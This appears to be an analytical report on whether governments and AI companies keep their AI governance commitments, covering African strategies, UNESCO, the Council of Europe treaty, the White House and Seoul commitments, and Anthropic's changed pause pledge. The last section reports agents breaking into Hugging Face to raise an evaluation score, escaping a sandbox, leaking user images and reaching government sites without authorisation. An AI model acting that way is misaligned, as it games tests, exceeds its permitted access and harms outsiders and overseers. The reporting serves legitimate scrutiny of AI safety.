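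Kenya may still be spending money on its AI strategy despite these figures. Costs can start low and rise later, donors and companies may pay for part of the strategy, and other ministries may hold relevant money under other headings. Spending on broadband and digital skills also helps with AI. But no budget line is named for the strategy, so evidence that Kenya has funded it would have to come from elsewhere.

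Kimumwe reports that, apart from Kenya, most African governments with an AI strategy or a draft of one give no overall budget or estimate, so they avoid this kind of test. Rwanda funds individual projects, while Egypt and Mauritius rely on the budgets of existing programmes. Kenya's gap is visible because Kenya published a figure, and it does not show that Kenya has done worse than countries that published none.

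Kimumwe thinks that missing funds often reflect a lack of political will. According to Le360, Global Index researchers attribute the differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than ambition. Kenya's numbers fit both explanations. A government that gives its whole technology sector KSh 8.6 billion would struggle to find another KSh 30 billion, but it also chose the size of the plan. A small dedicated allocation would have been affordable and shown intent. Lack of money is probably the larger cause because the shortfall is so big, but the absence of such an allocation suggests that AI was also a low priority.

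Splitting responsibility among agencies adds to the difficulty. In Rwanda, an office in the technology ministry is responsible for implementing the AI policy, the utilities regulator writes the ethical guidelines, and the cybersecurity authority oversees data protection. Ethiopia divides the work among its AI institute, the innovation ministry and several sector regulators. Kimumwe warns that such arrangements invite conflicting priorities and power struggles. Dividing the work can be sensible, since a health ministry knows more about medical AI than a telecoms regulator does, but the division makes it harder to say who is at fault when nothing happens.

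### Counting ratifications: the Malabo Convention

The African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, is closely related to the Union's later AI strategy but, unlike the strategy, needed ratification. The Union adopted it in 2014, and it entered into force on 8 June 2023, almost nine years later. Kimumwe counts 16 countries that have ratified it and 40 that have data protection laws.

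At least 24 countries therefore have a data protection law without having ratified the convention. Counting only ratifications would miss that most governments on the continent have legislated on data protection. The count can also overstate progress, because a state can ratify the convention and pass a law, then leave its data protection regulator without the money or independence to apply it. Kimumwe says this is a common problem, with regulators that lack clear funding and answer to political appointees rather than to parliament. A data protection law also meets only part of the convention, which covers cybersecurity as well.

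Lack of money cannot easily explain the missing ratifications. Ratifying a convention costs little compared with running a data protection authority, which these 24 or more governments had already taken on. They may have seen little to gain from ratifying because their own laws already served the convention's main purpose, or they may have objected to parts of the text.

Kimumwe suggests that poor local fit is another cause. Governments often draft laws and strategies without serious consultation and copy models from richer countries, so the results can be hard to apply. His example is the Union's protocol on women's rights, to which states including Algeria, Kenya and South Africa expressed strong reservations. The comparison is not very close, because women's rights touch on religion and custom more than most AI policy does. Lawyers Hub supplies better evidence. Many Africans label data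 and moderate content to prepare training material for foreign companies' models, but none of the national AI strategies it assessed explicitly deals with their working conditions. Governments would have been less likely to overlook these conditions if they had started from local needs.

### ASEAN's voluntary Guide

Governments have far fewer commitments to count under the ASEAN Guide. Its advice is mainly for organisations, so a member government can support it without promising to do anything by a particular date.

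Governments in the region have been active on AI, but this is poor evidence that the Guide is working. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Singapore's ethical frameworks and its AI Verify testing toolkit, Malaysia's national AI office, and Indonesia's national strategy and planned regulation. Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are still at an early stage of developing and using AI. Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022, two years before the Guide appeared, and would presumably have kept it without the Guide. An Indonesian regulation might follow the Guide or owe more to the EU's AI Act.

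ASEAN has limited enforcement power over its members and prefers consensus, working groups and informal monitoring. The Lowy Institute accepts that this flexibility lets very different countries take part and gives the poorer ones time to catch up, but it thinks the Guide could become insignificant without follow-through. As a first step, it proposes a regional review mechanism to make implementation more consistent across member states. It also wants each country to have a national AI office, with technical and financial help for countries that need it.

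A review would probably have to focus on governments. About 97 percent of the region's businesses are small or medium-sized, according to the Lowy Institute, and nobody could inspect them all. It would be much easier to check whether a government had translated the Guide, told businesses about it or used it when buying software.

ASEAN's progress is hard to judge mainly because its text contains few commitments that a government could visibly break. The poorer member states may also lack the capacity to carry it out. There is little basis for accusing governments of lacking the will, because they never agreed to do very much.

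### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has far more adopters. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarises the Recommendation's principles as human rights, transparency, fairness and human oversight. These are too general to score directly. In December 2022, about a year after the Recommendation, UNESCO launched a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which member states had requested to find out how prepared they were.

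By September 2026, 55 countries had a readiness report, according to *UNESCO giới thiệu ba công cụ mới về đạo đức AI* ("UNESCO introduces three new tools on AI ethics"), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper TG&VN. That is just over a quarter of the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. The article also reports that 58 countries were using the methodology and 77 were working with UNESCO on AI policy or skills. Using 77 as the total would raise the share to about 40 percent. ITU cites a UNESCO statement that the countries involved are largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, so the exercise has mostly reached countries that use AI systems built elsewhere.

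A finished assessment shows that a government has examined its situation, which is only a first step. The government also helps carry out its own assessment. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's report with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. UNESCO and India's information technology ministry jointly published India's report at a summit India was hosting, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Cooperation gives assessors access to officials and documents they might not otherwise see. It also gives a ministry a chance to influence the findings about itself, so the reports fall short of verification.

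There is little evidence that policy changed after UNESCO's assessments. El Salvador has tied its assessment to a national roadmap, and Mozambique has drafted its strategy with UNESCO's support. But governments that ask for an assessment are likely to be planning a policy already, and they may also be getting advice from elsewhere. The UN Development Programme, for example, runs its own national AI assessments, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports 26 completed and 10 under way. To show that UNESCO's assessments made a difference, researchers would have to compare laws, budgets and staff, rather than further plans, in similar countries with and without one.

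Repeating the assessment in the same country would be a simpler test. UNESCO designed the methodology to establish a country's status "at specific moments", so a second round could show what had changed. UNESCO has now released a revised version that pays more attention to women and people with disabilities. This may be an improvement, but a country's new results will not be fully comparable with its old ones unless UNESCO keeps a core of identical questions.

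In UNESCO's case, the evidence points to vague text and limited capacity. Principles such as fairness do not specify what a ministry should do next, and the demand for help suggests that many governments did not know where to start. The numbers are weaker evidence about political will, because some of the countries without a report may have lost interest, while others have well-staffed regulators and may have felt no need for one.

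### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Among other things, parties must ensure that AI systems do not undermine democratic institutions and must impose transparency requirements, such as identifying AI-generated content, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

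The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, but none has ratified the treaty more than two years after the first signatures.

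As with the Malabo Convention, the number of ratifications is a poor guide to how much has changed. The EU's ratification counts as one, although it covers the territory of 27 countries. But it may have changed very little there, because the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had passed before signing the convention. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow commitment. It could matter more once the convention is in force, because the EU could not then repeal those rules without replacing them.

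The convention's wording on companies is loose. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to those companies or take other appropriate measures. Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. Ukraine's declaration did not specify those measures, so a reviewer would have no list to check its actions against.

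The convention requires each party to report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. Each party must also have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance and is independent enough to do so. These requirements go further than anything in the ASEAN Guide, but they still depend on governments' own reports and on overseers that governments appoint. There are no international inspectors, and the reporting cannot start until the treaty is in force.

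Lack of money is probably not the reason for the slow ratifications, since the signatories include Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Two years is not long for a treaty, and some governments prefer to change their own laws before ratifying, so a state that has not ratified may be further ahead than one that has. From outside, this looks the same as a lack of political priority, but the two will become easier to tell apart as governments either introduce the necessary bills or let more years pass without doing so.

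## How much of what AI companies promised can be shown to have been done?

Researchers have examined AI companies' promises in more detail than governments' promises. They have scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, recorded which Seoul signatories published a safety framework, and graded the wording of those frameworks. Companies also report on their own conduct under the G7's Hiroshima code. The scores measure different things, even though they look alike, and a low score is often weak evidence of whether a company kept its word.

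### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments. The three-page White House document does not explain what a company must do to fulfil a commitment, so the researchers divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, for a total of 480 scores across the companies.

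Each score was based only on evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish. A company received a 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and a 0 otherwise.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently, and the whole team discussed their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people choosing scores by coin toss would have agreed on about half. The individual scores are therefore less certain than the averages.

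The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 percent. Two extra months can hardly explain that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of that group's high score reflects things those companies would have done anyway.

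| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or other proof of origin for AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
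| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The paper gives two average scores for protecting them because it treats Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero on this commitment, but the score table gives it full marks. The versions of the paper also differ slightly. The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues puts the overall average at 52 percent.

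The 92 percent for watermarks is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no models that produce audio or images. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls to 50 percent. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent on watermarks, higher than for any other commitment.

Other points took little effort to earn. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. All sixteen also belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, which was enough to earn the point for joining a forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

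### How one commitment became four indicators

The seventh commitment, "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", shows how much judgement these scores involve. In the text, companies commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working proactively to manage AI's risks. Wang and colleagues turned the first four items into indicators and left out the last, which almost any activity would have satisfied.

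A trust and safety team deals with harmful uses of a company's products. To earn the point for empowering this team, a company had to identify it publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Adobe described the work of its AI ethics engineering team, but its documents did not show that the team had any power.

Twelve companies got the point for safety research. Adobe again did not, because its researchers had studied fairness, which the scorers did not count as safety. Ten companies got the point for privacy and eleven for protecting children. The eleven included Adobe, which checks for known images of child abuse, and Meta, for its work with two child-protection organisations. Meta got the point even though it encrypts messages on its platforms in a way that hides the sexual exploitation of children, because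 the scorers had decided to credit any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing.

The sixteen companies earned 35 of the 64 available points, which gives the 55 percent in the table. A stricter team could reasonably have refused Meta its point, and a more lenient one could reasonably have counted Adobe's fairness research, because the White House never defined what counted as protecting children or advancing safety research. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt whether commitments this general mean much.

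### What a zero means

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. The sixth commitment, on public reporting, was the only one that required companies to publish anything, so a company could have carried out the other seven without publishing any evidence of it.

Adobe, Amazon and Anthropic received 35 zeros between them. The scorers' notes show that they found nothing relevant in 18 cases and insufficient evidence in the other 17. Adobe, for example, had its own staff attack its image generator, Firefly, but it was unclear which risks they had covered. Amazon described its red-teaming without giving the results. Anthropic described tools for managing access to its systems but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the model weights. It may well have restricted that access, but the scorers were right not to assume so.

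The commitments also applied only to certain models, which makes compliance harder to judge. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, but a company could argue that its promise never applied to that model.

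The points companies received are also weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on the companies' own documents. A 1 means that a company described its conduct in enough detail, and nobody verified the description. Companies assessed themselves even more generously. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find security flaws, as proof that it had met the commitment on outside reporting, but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta counted material it had released to the general public as sharing information with governments and other companies.

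Companies could easily remove part of this uncertainty. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one. Such a page is only a company's own account, but outsiders can use it to see where to look.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because a company that publishes nothing has not kept it. Companies can leave sensitive details out of the document, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify publishing nothing.

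In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR's list showed that eleven of the twenty signatories had published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. Seven had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, were the borderline cases. Nvidia published its framework later that year, bringing the total to twelve. The other six had still not published one when METR updated the list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. One of them, Mistral, came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

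Four of the six companies without a framework had signed in Seoul in May 2024, so late signing does not explain why they lack one. Later signatories had less time to prepare, and the UK government added some to its public list as late as 7 February 2025, days before the summit in France. But the two without a framework had ten more months after the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had met every component of the promise. On 19 February 2025 it announced that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI had each published a document by then, but the result is compatible with METR's count because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project also judged its contents. A company failed if it missed a single component,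 and some components leave plenty of room for argument, such as whether a risk threshold is definite enough.

### How much the frameworks promise

The twelve published frameworks differ greatly in what they commit a company to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed each one against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that a framework should state the greatest risk the company is willing to accept, such as a number of deaths from a chemical or biological attack.

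The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. Firm, detailed commitments scored well, while phrases such as "we may consider" scored badly. They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them under four headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance), each worth a quarter of the total.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33 and G42's at 24. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The median score was 18 percent, and Cohere's was the lowest, at 8.

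They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each point. This counters the complaint that the standard is unrealistic, because each provision that contributes to the 54 percent has been put in writing by at least one AI company. But no single company has adopted all of them, and doing so may be a greater burden than any of the twelve would accept.

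The gap is widest in governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75 percent but the median score is 20 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks give internal auditors no role, and most do not mention a senior executive responsible for risk. Companies in other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so an AI company could adopt them without new science. Analysing risk is harder, and even a company that copied the best provisions would score only 39 percent there. Every framework scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk the company will accept.

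None of these figures measures an implementation gap. The companies never promised to meet SaferAI's 65 criteria, so the median of 18 percent does not mean that a typical company has done 18 percent of what it promised. Cohere could be doing everything its framework says, and a company could score well while ignoring its own framework. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

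The scores also don't measure whether a framework would keep anyone safe. The researchers checked whether a provision was present without judging its quality, so a company gets credit for a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high. They describe their standard as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The scores are more informative about whether outsiders could check a company's conduct. If a framework states that the company will stop development when a model reaches a defined level, a reviewer with access to the test results can determine whether it did. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" stopping, the company can keep the promise by discussing it and then continuing development. SaferAI's researchers conclude that current frameworks help companies develop their own practices more than they help outsiders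 hold companies to account.

This focus on wording also explains why SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on optional language. Other scorecards also count safety research and published test results. SaferAI's ranking alone is therefore not enough to show which company is more careful.

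### Company reports under the Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) relies on companies to report on themselves. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring its code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD launched a reporting scheme in February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the scheme's first round in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering topics such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and tells users that content is AI-generated.

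According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation needs about three to four hours to complete the form. The organisation must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again within twelve months. The OECD then publishes the answers in full.

Under the scheme's rules, the OECD checks that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true. It can remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but the rules do not make anyone responsible for finding such cases. A company that files a false report is therefore unlikely to be caught, and the only penalty is removal from the list. The OECD also warns that listing a company does not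 mean it endorses the company or certifies that it complies with the code.

The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The organisations that filed included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 of the reports and found them hard to compare. Thirteen reports described organisation-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten did some of both. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's was 10 pages and Microsoft's was 60, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, though a short report may contain more links to other documents.

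Companies may not want their reports to be comparable. Bogen and colleagues report that when University of Tokyo researchers interviewed eleven participating organisations, they met objections to a proposed system for scoring or ranking the reports. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification, but they also found that filling in the form has some value inside a company because it makes departments coordinate and review what they do. If so, the scheme may improve conduct a little, even though the reports give outsiders no proof of what companies do.

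The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version in May 2026 and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. By 19 November, the OECD's public list contained 2026 reports from about 20 of them. Amazon and Mistral were among those still missing, but they had not yet broken their pledges, which had no deadline. Some earlier participants were late under the original rules, though. SoftBank and AI21, for example, had last reported in spring 2025, well over twelve months before.

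Meta, xAI and Nvidia are not on the list for either year. Their absence breaks no promise, since taking part is voluntary and companies never signed the Hiroshima code as they signed the White House commitments. But it means the scheme provides no information about three of the most important companies in the field.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reason to keep some of their safety work secret. A detailed account of how a developer guards its model weights would help a thief plan an attack, and Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure of security measures could weaken them. Companies may also lack permission to publish what they have shared with a government or a competitor.

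The White House indicators did not require such an account, however. To get all three points for protecting model weights, a company had to show that it kept the weights in a secure environment, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. Each indicator was publicly met by at least one company. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controls on access. Knowing that a programme exists helps a thief far less than knowing how it works, so companies have a strong security reason to withhold details but only a weak one to disclose nothing.

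A company might object that this reasoning puts pressure on everyone, because once well-protected companies confirm that they have a programme, silence from the others suggests that they lack one, and spies will know which companies to target first. But a company without a programme needs better security more than it needs secrecy.

Companies also have a less sympathetic motive for silence, which is to avoid legal liability. SaferAI's researchers point out that a detailed public commitment can expose a company to liability if it falls short. They add that frameworks exist to create this kind of accountability, which a company avoids by staying vague.

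Secrecy can explain only part of the low scores. The sixteen companies received 224 zeros on the White House indicators, of which 37 concern model weights and another 30 concern sharing information with governments and other companies. Even if secrecy were justified in all 67 of these cases, 70 percent of the zeros would remain. These include training courses, bug bounties and reports on a model's limitations, where a company has little to protect by staying silent.

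### Failure to act and failure to show

The same zeros give a rough idea of how much of the gap is a failure to act. If a company promised to publish something and the researchers could not find it, the company probably did not do it. But a company that promised to run internal tests could have run them without publishing anything. The table sorts the 224 zeros by how easily outsiders could have seen the work. Wang and colleagues did not group them this way, and some could reasonably go in a different row.

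| Would outsiders have seen the work? | Commitments | Zeros | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, because the promise was to publish | Public reporting | 40 | 18% |
| Usually, because the work involves the public | Rewards for reporting flaws; watermarks; help with society's challenges | 57 | 25% |
| Not necessarily | Red-teaming; information sharing; model weights; research on risks to society | 127 | 57% |

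The 40 zeros for public reporting are the strongest evidence that companies failed to act. Only five of the sixteen companies, for example, had reported their safety evaluations well enough to earn the point. Even for these zeros, the researchers may have missed a document or judged one too strictly. OpenAI, the top scorer, received a zero for reporting its model's limitations.

If the 57 zeros for publicly visible work also count as failures to act, the total is 97, or 43 percent of the gap. The other 127 could be failures to act or failures to show work that was done. Failure to act could therefore account for anywhere from 43 percent of the gap, if the companies secretly did all of that work, to 100 percent, if they did none of it.

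A crude assumption gives a figure between these extremes: that companies did the less visible work at the same rate as public reporting, where doing the work means publishing it. They met 64 percent of the public reporting indicators. The less visible work had 224 scores, which matches the total number of zeros only by coincidence. At the same rate, companies would have done the work for 144 of these scores, but they received points for 97. The remaining 47 would be work that they did but did not show, and the other 80 zeros for less visible work would be real failures to act. Across all indicators, failure to act would then account for 177 of the 224 zeros, or 79 percent, and failure to show for 21 percent.

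The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Publishing a description of a model costs less than building a secure environment for its weights, which suggests that companies did less of the hidden work than this estimate implies. But developers have their own reasons to guard their weights and test their products, regardless of what they promised the White House. The evidence supports a failure to act in roughly two-fifths of the cases, but the true share could be close to that or close to all of them.

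Six of the twenty Seoul signatories, or 30 percent, had failed to publish a framework by December 2025, and the share is 40 percent if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The other twelve had published one, some of them late or only in draft at first. The signatories also promised to follow their frameworks, but nobody has a comparable percentage for that, because METR's list does not record it and the Midas Project and SaferAI worked mainly from the same public documents.

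## Do AI companies keep safety commitments when keeping them is costly?

AI companies have met many of their commitments through easy steps, such as describing what their models can do. Commitments are harder to keep when doing so would delay or stop a model. In 2026, some companies weakened their promises before they could delay a model. But OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped training models when their published frameworks did not clearly oblige them to. In each case, it matters whether the company was following a written rule or a management decision, and whether outsiders could have known about it.

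### Anthropic's pledge to pause

SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework highest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, for example, needed the third level, ASL-3. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were also inadequate, it promised to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also promised not to train any other model at least as capable: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

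Anthropic removed this rule in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version lists recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic itself plans to keep its ASL-3 protections and work on further safeguards. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report must explain whether, and why, Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead.

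Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, but what they require of it depends on its competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Version 2.2, if required safeguards are missing | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it loses its lead |
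| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, though Anthropic might lower its requirements | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing | Pause | No firm commitment; Anthropic uses its best judgement |

Under the old version, Anthropic had to pause unless a rival's conduct justified an exception. Now it must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals. Such evidence is scarce because hardly anyone outside a company can verify what safeguards it has. Anthropic's remaining promises would therefore apply more often if somebody checked the other companies' safeguards.

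### Clauses about competitors

The old pledge also had an exception based on competitors' conduct. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 change was therefore smaller than a comparison of the main texts suggests, although it turned an exception into the normal case.

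Other companies besides Anthropic also look at their rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

It makes some sense to measure only the risk that a model adds to those already available. If one company already sells a model that helps amateurs make a weapon, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. But suppose company A drops a safeguard because company B lacks it, and company C then drops it because neither A nor B has it. A and C can each truthfully say that they added little danger, but none of the three companies now has the safeguard.

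Under Anthropic's own policy, if the company judges that the industry's overall risk is high and cites its rivals' conduct to justify continuing, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the Risk Report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. These rules make it harder for the company to relax its commitments quietly, but they set no minimum level of safety.

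### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company took precautions anyway, but it had a weak case for asking governments and rivals to do the same.

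Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and to safeguards that no company could provide alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A pledge to pause until such security existed could have kept Anthropic paused for years. The company argued that developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

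These are serious arguments, but a company that just wanted to keep selling models could make most of them too. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen", so nobody can know whether it would have kept the pledge. Because the company changed the rule before that situation arose, a compliance review would find no breach. The change made the commitment shallower, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, without widening the implementation gap.

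Anthropic's earlier record is better. Its policy led it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. The company seems to have kept a moderately expensive commitment and revised a potentially very expensive one before having to meet it.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is cautiously sympathetic. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not keep. It welcomes the new reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

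Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations that its two promises do not cover. This may be sincere, but an outsider could rarely show that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Other companies have also retreated, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

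Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

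The grades are weak evidence of whether companies keep costly promises, since Anthropic came first in the same year that it dropped its pledge. Missing information may also have affected the grades. None of the three failing companies answered the survey, although Alibaba didn't answer it either and did not fail. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have graded more generously. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies like itself that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

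None of these objections weakens the finding about pause commitments much. Anyone can check it by comparing a company's old framework with its new one, and in Anthropic's case the comparison supports it.

### The pauses of 2026

Soon after the index appeared, companies began to pause training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

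In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* ("OpenAI backs Anthropic's call to slow AI down") links the pause to several security breaches. In one, an agent exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. In another, OpenAI's systems gained unauthorised access to government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

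*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents at Anthropic had come to light in late July, one of them involving unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a slowdown that no incident had prompted. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

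| Event | Did the published framework require it? | What prompted it | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, July and August | Unclear | A breach of another company; a sandbox escape | From OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Unclear | Several security breaches | From OpenAI |
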